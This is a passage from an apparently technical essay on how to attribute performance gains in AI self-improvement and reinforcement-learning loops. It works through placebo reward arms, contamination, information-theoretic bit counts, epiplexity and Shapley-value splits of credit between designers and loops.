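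An ablation that removes the training altogether also removes the practice, the prompts and the weight changes, so the loop gets credit for all 29.1 points. A placebo arm removes only the information in the marks, so in this experiment it separates the checker's contribution from the effects of running the procedure at all. The same method works in other loops, for instance by shuffling the scores that an improver sees.

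The 7.7 points are still not the checker's full share of the credit, because true marks may produce much of the same gain by a different route. With true marks, the model's use of code rose at first, then gradually declined as the model got better at reasoning in words. Where both routes lead to the same gain, subtracting one arm's gain from the other's doesn't show how to divide the credit.

A placebo arm also contains designer input, such as the prompt. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to train an OLMo model on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, so the prompt has an effect even when the task and rewards are meaningless.

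### Memorised problems and low starting scores

Qwen's training data may also have included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the unfinished problems. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen reproduced none of the problems from a benchmark released after the model. Training with random rewards could therefore help the model recall answers rather than work them out.

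Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, true rewards steadily improved Qwen, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse. This supports the memory explanation, but long calculations are also a different kind of problem from competition questions, and Qwen may have had no better habit for random rewards to strengthen.

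*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) argues that random rewards can help even when the benchmarks are not contaminated. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and lists GRPO's limit, contamination and the strength of the starting model as competing explanations. It considers the question open because the experiments used different prompts, settings and models.

All these gains also depend on how researchers score the model before training. Shao and colleagues measured 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. Chen and colleagues, who used different prompts and accepted a correct answer in any box, measured 64.5% for the same model and benchmark. After training with true rewards, the scores were almost equal, at 78.5% and 77.5%, so the gains of 29.1 and 13.0 points differed mainly because of the starting scores. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by Shao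 and colleagues, an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. It is worth spending an afternoon on the base model's prompt before crediting a loop with a gain.

### Training on the problem itself

Reinforcement learning usually prepares a model for many future problems. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues used it in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) to find one very good solution to one problem. Their method, TTT-Discover, starts with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. In each of 50 steps, the model makes 512 attempts and then trains on them. The baseline is the best of the same total number of attempts, 25,600, made independently by the original model.

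Ordinary training maximises the average reward, but here only the best attempt matters. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

log E[e^(βR)]

where R is the reward and β determines how strongly the best attempts dominate. With β = 3, an attempt with a reward of 2 gets about 20 times the weight of one with a reward of 1. The method also begins many attempts from good earlier solutions.

The trained runs set new records on Erdős' minimum overlap problem (0.380876, down from 0.380924, where lower is better), a past programming contest and a biology task. They also produced a program for Nvidia's A100 chip that ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. The reward distributions for that program's task show that the model's typical attempts improved during training, which independent sampling can't achieve however long it continues.

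Matching the number of attempts makes the comparison much fairer but doesn't isolate the effect of training, because TTT-Discover differs from the baseline both in updating the weights and in building on earlier solutions. One could separate the two effects by freezing the weights while still reusing solutions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did run OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve with a frozen model, for 25,600 attempts, but its prompts grew so long that many attempts ran out of space before the model finished its answer. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) sets out a stricter protocol, with 320 attempts in each arm and the same model, prompt and sampling settings, so that the arms differ only in whether the attempts are used as training data.

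A TTT-Discover run costs about $500, weight updates included, so a test matched on money would allow the baseline more attempts.

### Checkers, costs and the base model

pass@k counts a problem as solved if a correct answer appears anywhere among the attempts, but somebody still has to find it. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. Its pass@10 is 89%, yet a majority vote over many attempts will almost always choose the wrong answer. For code with good tests or proofs in Lean, a checker can pick out the right attempt, so repeated sampling is a realistic alternative to training. For a question whose answer nobody knows how to check, the base model's pass@256 has little practical value.

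Training costs money once, while repeated sampling costs money for every question. If training costs T, an attempt costs c, and one trained attempt replaces m attempts by the base model, training pays for itself after

T / ((m − 1) × c)

questions. With invented costs of $10,000 for training and one cent per attempt, that is a million questions at the MATH-500 rate of about two, and about 143,000 at *KARL*'s rate of eight. TTT-Discover has to recover its training cost on a single problem, so it needs a result that sampling would not have found at the same price.

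If the base model could already solve a problem, the loop gets less credit for the solution, and more goes to the people who wrote the text the model learned from and the engineers who chose the data and trained it. Earlier loops may also have contributed, possibly a good deal. In one of Yue and colleagues' programming tests, the starting model had learned from the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning.

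## Counting the bits that designers and loops supply

If a model can already solve most of the problems it trains on, it has little left to learn from them. We can measure how little by counting information in bits. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits, so picking one of 8 base models takes 3 bits and picking one of 1,000 takes about 10.

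At least three different quantities come in bits, and they can differ enormously for the same input:

- **Description length** is the number of bits it takes to write something down.
- **Active information** measures how many times likelier success becomes when an input is supplied.
- **Capacity** is the largest number of bits that something can carry, such as a set of rewards or a file of weights.

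### Description length and the log t bound

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, because no program much shorter than the record will print it. Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages. No program can calculate K(x) for every x, but the length of any program that prints x and stops is an upper limit on K(x).

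Matt Mahoney, a programmer, applied this kind of reasoning to self-improvement in *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), a post to a mailing list about the future of AI. He asked for a simulated world in which agents make themselves more intelligent. He required that no external fitness function select the agents and that nobody tell them how to improve. The Darwin Gödel Machine would fail the first requirement because people chose its benchmark.

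In such a closed world, one can work out how much complexity a loop could add. Let s₀ be everything present at the start, including the program, its data and any tests it runs on itself. If the process is deterministic, s₀ fixes every later state. The state after t steps, s_t, therefore has a short description: "start from s₀, run for t steps and print the result". A program that does this needs s₀, the number t and a few fixed instructions of length c, so

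K(s_t) ≤ K(s₀) + K(t) + c

Writing t in binary takes about log₂ t bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. For a trillion steps, a standard code needs 50 bits in total. Running the loop for twice as long adds about one bit.

The derivation holds whether the loop rewrites its own code or only a data file. A few months later, Mahoney announced a "rather trivial" self-improving program. A correspondent named Denis replied in the thread *A model of RSI* that program and data are not substantially different, so a program "rewriting itself" is an illusion, which is correct in terms of description length.

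The blog post *Complexity and Intelligence* discusses an argument that also uses the bound, this time against self-improving minds. According to the argument, if a mind cannot build anything much more complex than itself, it cannot build anything much more intelligent. A reply in the discussion *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* points out that an interpreter has a fixed complexity but can run programs of any complexity when it receives them as data. The argument also ignores running time. A short program could in principle play perfect Go by examining every possible continuation, but it would never finish its first move. A loop that turned this program into one that finds a good move within a minute would add almost no complexity but a great deal of value.

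A loop can also become more complex without getting better, for example by adding the results of real coin tosses to its code at every step.

The bound also depends on what counts as part of the start. For a coding agent, s₀ includes the base model's weights, which take up billions of bits. If the agent's random choices come from a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short seed into a long string, s₀ also includes the seed. If the agent can look things up on the internet, as in Karpathy's autoresearch, the world is no longer closed and new information can enter at any step. In the undated post *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, Mahoney guessed that even the smallest possible starting program must be as complex as the hardware or programming language it runs on, plus a model of its environment of unknown complexity.

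Nearly all of a closed loop's description length is already present at the start, whether the loop triples a benchmark score or achieves nothing. Description length is therefore a poor measure of the loop's contribution.

### Active information

A measure of an input's effect has to take success into account. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, start with the chance p that a random search succeeds and the chance q that it succeeds with some knowledge of the problem. They call −log₂ p the endogenous information, which measures the original difficulty, and −log₂ q the exogenous information, the difficulty that remains. The difference is the active information:

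I₊ = log₂(q / p)

Their example is a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. Eight different tries have an 8 in 100,000 chance of opening it, which is a difficulty of 13.6 bits. Somebody who knows that all the digits are even has only 3,125 combinations left, so the chance rises to 8 in 3,125 and the difficulty drops to 8.6 bits. The knowledge is worth 5 bits, one for each wheel. False knowledge has a negative value, because a person who tries only even digits will never open the lock if the digits are odd.

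More attempts also count as active information. When success is rare, Q random attempts are about Q times as likely to succeed as one, so they are worth log₂ Q bits. For example, 1,024 attempts are worth 10 bits, only one bit more than 512 attempts.

Dembski and Marks complain that researchers often give a search algorithm "full credit" for solving a problem without measuring how hard the problem was or how much knowledge the programmer had put in. They ask researchers to report both numbers. The request is reasonable and applies equally well to self-improvement loops, but many scientists are suspicious of it because of its origin.

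### The dispute over evolution

William Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that life shows evidence of a designer. He and Robert Marks analysed programs including "Weasel", which the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote to illustrate cumulative selection. It starts with 28 random characters and changes them until they read "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". Felsenstein (2009) explains in *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* that random typing would take about 10⁴⁰ tries to produce this phrase, while one version of the program takes about 728. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio is about 124 bits.

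These bits come from the target phrase, which the program contains. The phrase has 28 characters, each drawn from 27 possibilities, so it takes 28 × log₂ 27 = 133 bits to write down. The search uses a score that measures how close each attempt is to the phrase. The 728 tries account for the other 9.5 bits.

Dembski said the article supported intelligent design, because the information in nature must also come from somewhere. Felsenstein, an evolutionary biologist, replied that it could come from the way fitness changes between similar organisms. If a small genetic change usually has a small effect, natural selection can find improvements step by step. Ordinary physics may be enough to explain why the effects are usually small. Most things interact only weakly, so moving a pebble in a garden doesn't rearrange the trees and fences.

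In *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (Panda's Thumb, 2015), Felsenstein accepts the theorems but objects to their standard of comparison, which is an average over every possible search, including "downright crazy" ones that ignore fitness or prefer less fit organisms. Any population whose members reproduce and differ in fitness will beat that average without needing a designer to intervene.

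Other critics object to the word "information". Tellgren (2007), in *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"*, observes that the measure is the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities, under a new name. Tom English proposed a "conservation of information" in 1996, and Dembski and Marks cite English's work. English (2014), in *Response to Denyse O'Leary at Salvo*, withdrew the idea with "huge embarrassment". English writes that search methods are biased towards different solutions, and that a method that happens to be biased towards the target does not contain information about it.

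These criticisms seriously weaken the conclusion about life. They have much less force against using log₂(q/p) to compare two versions of a loop, where everybody agrees that people wrote the prompts and the evaluator. English's point still matters there, because the ratio describes a difference in success rates and does not attribute that difference to any one part. Weasel does no better than random typing unless it has both the score and a search that uses it, so assigning all 124 bits to the programmer is a decision about credit, not a result of the calculation.

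Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer (2022) prove in *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning* that if a search stops as soon as it reaches its target, its active information grows with running time until it equals the full difficulty of the problem, even if the search uses no knowledge when choosing its moves. This makes the bits even harder to assign, because a random sampler with a reliable checker will gain every available bit if it runs for long enough. Comparisons in bits therefore need equal budgets, just as comparisons in points do.

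### How many bits the circle-packing hints were worth

The estimate of 1.6 bits for ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing hints is log₂(1 ÷ ⅓), because all three runs with the hints reached the known bound, compared with one of three runs without them. The estimate is very uncertain because there were so few runs.

Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer give formulas for the sampling error. For n runs with the hints and m runs without them, the standard error in bits is approximately

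(1 / ln 2) × √[(1 − q)/(nq) + (1 − p)/(mp)]

For the six runs, this comes to 1.2 bits, which is still too low because all three runs with hints succeeded, so the estimate of q is 1 and the formula adds no uncertainty for it. Exact 95% confidence intervals put the success rate between 29% and 100% with hints, and between 1% and 91% without. Combining the extremes of these intervals gives a range from −1.6 to +6.9 bits, so the hints might have made success less likely, or more than a hundred times more likely.

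A useful estimate would take far more runs. If the true rates were 90% and 30%, reducing the standard error to 0.2 bits would require about 127 runs with the hints and 127 without. At $20 a run, that would cost about $5,000.

The value of the hints also depends on what counts as success. Independent sampling with the short prompt reached a total radius of 2.632. If the target had been 2.63 instead of the known bound, perhaps all six runs would have succeeded, and the hints would have been worth nothing.

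The hints were much longer than 1.6 bits, whatever their exact value. Dembski and Marks put English text at about 4 bits per character, based on letter frequencies alone. At that rate, a 60-word hint of about 350 characters is around 1,400 bits long. A good compressor would probably still leave several hundred bits. Most of those bits encode the phrasing of the advice or things the model would have tried anyway.

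There is one firm connection between a hint's length and its value. Suppose the hint is k bits long. A searcher who doesn't have it could guess k bits at random and would guess correctly one time in 2ᵏ. This searcher succeeds with a probability of at least q / 2ᵏ, so

log₂(q / p) ≤ k

A hint can't be worth more bits than it contains if the searcher without it is allowed to guess, but real baselines usually don't guess. The Hyperagents starting agent scored 0.0 on paper review because of its answer format, so p is zero and a one-sentence instruction about the format would have infinite active information. That infinite value mostly reflects a badly chosen baseline.

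### Koza's ratio

John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming, proposed a less formal comparison before the active information measure existed. Genetic programming starts with a population of random programs and breeds the better ones over many generations. Koza's A/I ratio divides what the artificial method delivers by the intelligence people supply when they apply it to a problem.

A high ratio was a selling point. Koza (2000), *Human-competitive machine intelligence by means of genetic programming*, says genetic programming had met a goal set by the computer scientist Arthur Samuel: "Tell the computer what to do, not how to do it." The abstract of a later talk, *Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Programming*, reports 36 results that compete with human work. Fourteen of them infringed a 20th-century patent or did the same job as the patented invention.

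A patent is good evidence that people once found a result valuable and not obvious, so it gives some basis for estimating the top of Koza's ratio. The bottom is harder to estimate because it includes the work of choosing the building blocks and writing the fitness test, and the ratio has no unit for that work. One can still use the ratio to compare two runs that reach the same result. If the second run gets there without the expert hints given to the first, its ratio is higher, although nobody can say by how much.

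Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes a similar ratio and gives it a unit. It divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the system's description length. A table of memorised answers gets longer with every answer, while a short program for multiplication works for any pair of numbers. But the description length includes both what people wrote and what a loop added, so this ratio does not separate their contributions either.

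### Learning to reason with 13 parameters

Capacity can be easier to count, because engineers know how large their files are. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for the smallest change to a language model that still lets reinforcement learning improve it. The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, and GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems.

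Their method builds on LoRA, a common technique that freezes the model and trains a small addition to each weight matrix W. Even the smallest LoRA for a model of this size has millions of parameters. Morris and colleagues replaced the addition with

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V come from the original weights and capture their strongest directions. The matrices P₁ to Pᵤ are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, and many layers can share them. With 13 such numbers of 16 bits each, the whole update is 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

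The table compares reinforcement learning with supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions.

| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training needs more capacity because the training data doesn't mark which features of a worked solution matter, so the model has to learn the wording along with the method. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the solutions itself, and the only new information about the task is in the rewards.

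One can calculate a ceiling for that information. A reward is either 0 or 1, so it carries at most one bit. The training set has 7,500 problems, the model made 4 attempts at each, and the training went through the set 3 times:

7,500 × 4 × 3 = 90,000 bits

The actual amount was lower, because a predictable reward carries less than one bit. If the model answered correctly 76% of the time throughout, each reward would carry 0.80 bits, for a total of about 72,000. At 91%, each would carry 0.44 bits, for a total of about 39,000. In either case, the 13 parameters could store no more than 208 of those bits.

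The 208 bits come to less than 0.03 bits for each of the 7,500 problems, so the update cannot be a store of memorised answers. The ability to solve the problems must have come almost entirely from the original model. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, perhaps towards longer solutions. They also note that Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen for the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems before.

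The designers also supplied some bits during the experiment. For each update size, they tried seven learning rates and kept the best, a choice worth at most log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits. The 208 bits also exclude the random matrices and the rule for sharing parameters, which are needed to interpret the 13 numbers.

The 208 bits are an upper limit on what the loop stored, not a measure of how hard the right values were to find. Finding them would take only about 3 bits if one in ten random settings of the 13 numbers worked as well as the loop's, but about 30 bits if one in a billion did. Testing a few thousand random settings would help to estimate that fraction.

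Counting capacity also works for loops that edit code. In Karpathy's run of 700 autoresearch experiments, 20 produced useful changes. There are about 2¹²⁸ ways to choose 20 experiments out of 700, so the decisions to keep or discard carried roughly 128 bits. The agent could also read the loss after each experiment, which gave it more information than those decisions did. But the agent's language model wrote the code for the changes, and a list of which changes worked is short compared with that code.

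### Two starting scores for one model

The gain from the 13 parameters is less certain than the size of the update, because the paper gives two starting scores for the same model on GSM8K. The score is 76% in the comparison with supervised training and 88.2% in a table of several mathematics benchmarks. A separate run with 13 parameters, trained on harder problems, raises the score from 88.2% to 91.8%.

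Morris and colleagues took the second starting score, along with the other scores for untrained and fully trained models in that table, from an earlier study by Zeng and colleagues. That study was about base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions. The 88.2% may therefore come from a different version of the model, or from a different prompt and scoring procedure. It could also be a mix-up, since the same table gives exactly 76.0% for the smaller 3-billion-parameter model.

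The lower figure fits the first experiment better. Supervised training with 13 parameters reached 83%, which would be a loss if the model had started at 88.2%. But if the model can score 88.2% with a good prompt, much of the 15-point gain may come from learning to answer in the expected format.

| | Start of 76% | Start of 88.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Score with 13 parameters | 91% | 91.8% |
| Gain in points | 15 | 3.6 |
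| Share of errors removed | 63% | 31% |
| Active information per problem | 0.26 bits | 0.06 bits |
| Size of the update | 208 bits | 208 bits |

The gain is about four times as large with the lower starting score. The update is 208 bits in both columns, so its size doesn't help decide which gain to credit to the training.

### The AlphaZero paradox

Self-play is a problem for all these counts. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ask where the information in AlphaZero's network came from. The program had no human games to learn from, only the rules and a training algorithm, both short. By the log t bound, the trained network contains hardly more information than the rules, the algorithm and the random seed together. Claude Shannon's theory of communication leads to the same conclusion, because it counts information only in random outcomes, and a deterministic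 process has none. Yet the network is large and plays better than any human. Finzi and colleagues think that a theory in which AlphaZero learned almost nothing leaves out something important.

Classical estimates of a game's capacity can be small. *The Entropy of Artificial Intelligence and a Case Study of AlphaZero* (Zhang, Chen and Peng, 2018), a short preliminary paper, sets a limit of log₂(361!), or about 2,552 bits (319 bytes), on what an agent can extract from Go. But 361! is the number of orders in which stones could fill the board, so the figure is closer to the information in one long game than in a strategy, which needs a reply to every position.

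Finzi and colleagues resolve the paradox by limiting the observer's computing time. An observer with unlimited time can work out the best move in every position from the rules of Go alone, so it gains nothing from AlphaZero's network. A real player can't do this calculation, and so can learn a great deal from the network.

Their measure, epiplexity, puts this idea into numbers. Take some data X and consider every model P that runs within a time limit T. Describing the data with a model takes two parts, the model itself and whatever the model fails to predict. The best model minimises their total length:

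|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the model in bits. The second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data given the model. For the best model, the first term is the epiplexity, the structure an observer with this time limit can learn, and the second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random.

A smooth colour gradient has little entropy and little epiplexity. A picture with its pixels shuffled has a lot of entropy but almost no epiplexity, because there is nothing to learn from it. Photographs of animals and the inner workings of an algorithm have much more epiplexity.

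Conway's Game of Life shows how computation can create this kind of structure. A few simple rules determine which squares of a grid are on at the next step. When a computer applies them repeatedly, patterns appear that move across the grid and collide in predictable ways. An observer with unlimited time can simulate every square and doesn't need to know about these patterns. An observer with less time does better by learning the kinds of pattern and how they behave, so its best model is longer than the rules and describes patterns that nobody wrote into them.

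Likewise, a short program could in principle regenerate AlphaZero's 21 million self-play games of Go from the rules, the training code and the seed. But the loop has created information for an observer who lacks the compute to repeat the training, because that observer has to store the regularities instead, such as how ladders work and which shapes are weak.

Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from a model's training curve, as the area between the curve and the final loss. For example, if a model's loss falls in a straight line from 3 bits per token to 2 over 10 million tokens and then stays there, the area is ½ × 1 × 10 million, so the model has absorbed roughly 5 million bits of structure. Finzi and colleagues also describe a more rigorous method, which adds up the differences between a teacher model's predictions and a student's as the student learns.

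Epiplexity is a better description of what self-play achieves than Kolmogorov complexity is, but it isn't enough to divide the credit. The designers chose the rules, the tree search and the network, which take few bits to describe even though the result depends heavily on them. People also paid for the computing. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task. For example, a loop could give a network detailed knowledge of a game that nobody plays.

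The amount of information created also depends on the observer's computing power. If computers became so fast that anyone could repeat AlphaZero's training in a second, the short program would be enough, and the epiplexity of the games would drop to about the length of that program. The computing that AlphaZero's network saves may therefore be a more natural measure of the loop's contribution, much as KataGo's multipliers measure human ideas by the computing they save.

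### Why bits are not units of credit

A single bit can determine whether a run succeeds. Suppose a programmer enters the reward with the wrong sign, so that training favours wrong answers. Correcting the sign takes one bit. The programmer may write several thousand bits of comments that have no effect on the run.

Active information avoids this problem because it measures effects, but interactions complicate it, as they do any measure of effects. Suppose a system succeeds 1% of the time with neither hints nor a loop, 4% with the hints alone, 2% with the loop alone and 32% with both. The hints and the loop together add log₂ 32 = 5 bits. Adding the hints first credits them with 2 bits and the loop with 3. Adding the loop first credits the loop with 1 bit and the hints with 4. Taking logarithms makes the two contributions sum to the total, but the split still depends on the order.

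Bit counts work better as limits than as shares of credit. A 208-bit update can't hold the answers to 7,500 problems, and 90,000 rewards of 0 or 1 can't convey more than 90,000 bits about which attempts were right. Such limits can rule out some explanations of a gain before anyone runs an ablation. For the Qwen model, they rule out training as the source of most of the knowledge behind its answers, whichever starting score is correct.

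## Splitting a gain with Shapley values

When two inputs interact, the Shapley value averages each input's contribution over all possible orders of adding them, so we don't have to choose which to add first. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s to divide what a group of players wins by cooperating.

Suppose a system has n contributors, and let v(S) be its score when only the contributors in the group S are present. The Shapley value of contributor i is

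φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S that doesn't include i, including the empty group. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is what i adds by joining S. With two contributors, the fraction is always ½, so each gets the average of what it adds alone and what it adds after the other has joined.

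Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole gain.
- Symmetry: two contributors that add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- Null player: a contributor that never changes the score gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the score is the sum of two test scores, each contributor's share is the sum of its shares on the two tests.

Additivity is harder to defend as fair than the other conditions, but the formula can be derived without it. It also follows from efficiency, symmetry and the condition that a contributor's share may depend only on what that contributor adds to each group.

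### Dividing the Hyperagents gain

In Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues ran ablations that removed two inputs: self-change, which lets the improver rewrite itself, and the archive that the designers built. On robot reward design, the median score was 0.060 for the starting agent, 0.116 with self-change only, 0.213 with the archive only, and 0.372 with both.

| Order | Self-change adds | Archive adds |
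|---|---|---|
| Self-change first | 0.056 | 0.256 |
| Archive first | 0.159 | 0.153 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.1075 | 0.2045 |

The averages add up to the gain of 0.312, so self-change gets 34% of the credit and the archive 66%. The losses from removing each input separately, 0.159 and 0.256, add up to 0.415 because they count the interaction of 0.103 twice. Shapley values split the interaction equally between the two inputs.

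One of the four scores is a substitute, because nobody ran the system for 100 turns with neither self-change nor an archive. The calculation uses the untouched starting agent's score, 0.060, instead. A run without either input might have found some improvements. If it had reached 0.100, for example, only 0.272 would be left to divide, with 0.0875 going to self-change and 0.1845 to the archive. The percentages would change only slightly, to 32% and 68%, but using the 0.060 baseline would credit the two inputs with a gain of 0.040 that plain trial and error would have produced.

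The same calculation works for the other tests that removed both inputs, with the same substitute for the missing run. The table shows the Hyperagents scores multiplied by 100.

| System and test | Start | Self-change only | Archive only | Both | Credit to self-change | Credit to archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 20.0 | 23.0 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 7.0 (23%) | 23.0 (77%) |
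| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | 14.0 | 14.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 5.0 (21%) | 19.0 (79%) |
| Hyperagents, robot rewards | 6.0 | 11.6 | 21.3 | 37.2 | 10.75 (34%) | 20.45 (66%) |
| Hyperagents, paper review | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.0 | 35.5 (50%) | 35.5 (50%) |

The transfer experiment on mathematics grading tested all four combinations, so there is no missing result to substitute for. Of the median gain of 0.630, the transferred improver's share is 0.575, or 91%, and the old task agent's is 0.055. Using means instead of medians, the improver's share is 88%. But an earlier run of the loop had produced both parts, so this calculation doesn't divide credit between the loop and its designers.

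### Paper review and Lenat's 60/40

On paper review, the Shapley value gives self-change and the archive half the gain each, as it would for any two inputs that achieve nothing separately and something together. The even split therefore doesn't show that they were equally important. It also depends on the zero scores, which mostly reflect the answer format. Suppose the designers had supplied a working format and the scores had been 0.50 with neither input, 0.55 with self-change alone, 0.65 with the archive alone and 0.71 with both. Self-change would then get 26% of the gain and the archive 74%.

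Lenat's 60/40 split of the credit for the Traveller victory has the opposite problem, a precise ratio without the scores to support it. With two contributors, the difference between their Shapley values equals the difference between what each achieves alone. If neither could have won the tournament alone, their Shapley values are equal.

A finer measure could give 60/40. Suppose Lenat's own fleet won 30 of 100 simulated battles, EURISKO's unedited fleet won 12, and Lenat and EURISKO together won 90. Lenat's share would be 54 wins and the program's 36. These numbers are invented, and many others would give the same ratio.

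Game theorists also use weighted Shapley values, which divide interactions unequally. With weights of 60 and 40, the tournament win would split 60/40, but only because someone chose those weights beforehand. Lenat's estimate makes more sense as a choice of weights than as the result of a calculation.

### Lewontin's objection

Lewontin would have rejected all of these percentages, because he denied that interacting causes have shares in a single outcome. We can find out how tall a plant would be with less water or more fertiliser, but even with more data we couldn't find out how many centimetres of its present height come from the water, because no such number exists.

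Geneticists had tried to avoid this difficulty by dividing the differences in height across a population between genes and environment, rather than dividing one person's height. Lewontin replied that this was a different question. Removing one source of variation can even increase the total. If everyone moved to a single environment in which genetic differences matter more, heights would vary more than before.

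Lewontin wanted researchers to study the "norm of reaction", which gives the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. One example plots the survival of fruit fly larvae with different chromosomes at three temperatures. Many of the curves cross, so which chromosome is best depends on the temperature. Self-improvement loops can behave similarly. The expert prompt for circle packing helped ShinkaEvolve but slightly lowered the scores of the sampling baselines, so an average of these effects would describe neither case.

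The exception is when the causes are additive, which is different from Shapley's additivity axiom. If hints add 10 points with or without a loop, and the loop adds 5 with or without hints, their contributions are 10 and 5 on any reasonable account, and so are their Shapley values. Lewontin warned against assuming additivity merely because it is simple, or because interactions look small within the narrow range tested.

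The philosopher Northcott later extended this criticism and proposed a different measure of causal strength. Lewontin's own advice was to "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities".

### A fairness rule or a measurement

One can reply that the Shapley value is a fairness rule, so it doesn't depend on a hidden fact about each party's share. Business partners can agree on a rule for dividing a profit without finding out how much of it each one "really" produced. If they choose the Shapley value, the four axioms make clear what they are agreeing to.

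The Shapley split is a good answer when people have something to divide. Suppose one team wrote the hints, another built the loop, and they share a prize. Either team could have refused to take part, so it is reasonable to split equally the part of the prize that neither could have won alone. But the teams might prefer to reward effort, or to pay more to the team that took the greater risk, and the Shapley axioms don't include either consideration.

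The Shapley value is a weaker answer when one of the contributors is a program. An archive can't refuse to cooperate and has no claim to a fair reward. People who ask how much a loop contributed usually want to predict something or decide what to build, and a fair division doesn't give them the information they need. In the robot experiment, self-change has a Shapley value of 0.1075, but removing it lowers performance by 0.159, and adding it without an archive raises performance by only 0.056.

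Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, calls the value an "unbiased measure" of a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. This quantity is well defined. If we toss a coin to decide whether to include the archive and then add self-change, the expected improvement is 0.1075. But the coin toss is arbitrary, because nobody who runs Hyperagents decides whether to include the archive that way.

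So the reply answers Lewontin's objection only by giving up the claim people usually want to make, that self-change caused a certain fraction of the improvement. Lewontin is right that no such fraction exists. The 34% is a correct average over imaginary orders of adding the inputs, and it may be a fair way to divide a prize. Because the orders are weighted equally, the result doesn't depend on which combinations happen to be common, a problem Lewontin found in the analysis of variance. It still depends on which inputs we list and what we compare them with.

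### Compute and algorithms

Researchers have used Shapley values to divide the progress of AI as a whole between better algorithms and more computing and data. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) studied image classifiers tested on the ImageNet benchmark. They fitted a statistical model that predicts a classifier's accuracy from its publication year, computing and data. They then changed these three inputs, one at a time, from an old classifier's values to a new one's, and averaged each input's effect over all six possible orders.

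*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used the same approach for 231 language models. It split the contribution of scaling into larger models and more data, and the contribution of algorithms into more efficient use of model size and more efficient use of data. The table combines these four contributions into two shares, one for scaling and one for algorithms.

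| Old and new model | Algorithms | Scaling |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 (images) | 65% | 35% |
| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 (images) | 44% | 56% |
| 2012 recurrent network to 2016 LSTM (text) | 41% | 59% |
| 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3 (text) | 19% | 81% |
| 2018 transformer to GPT-2 (text) | 5% | 95% |

Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the improvement in language models to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms. They say the analysis only weakly supports the view that scaling mattered more. The inputs usually changed together, so their effects are hard to separate. Faster algorithmic progress would give algorithms a larger share, but its estimated speed is also uncertain. In the preprint, their preferred model implies that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, it halves every 6.1 months, with a 90% interval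 of 3.3 to 11.3 months.

A more basic problem is that most of the combinations never existed. Nobody trained a 2012 recurrent network with as much computing power as GPT-3, so its score has to be estimated from the statistical model. Ho and colleagues' preferred version assumes that a year of progress makes computing more efficient by the same factor at every scale. But other versions they tried, in which the benefits of scale change over time, fitted the data almost as well. The data therefore don't determine how strongly algorithms and scale interact, and a Shapley calculation depends on that interaction.

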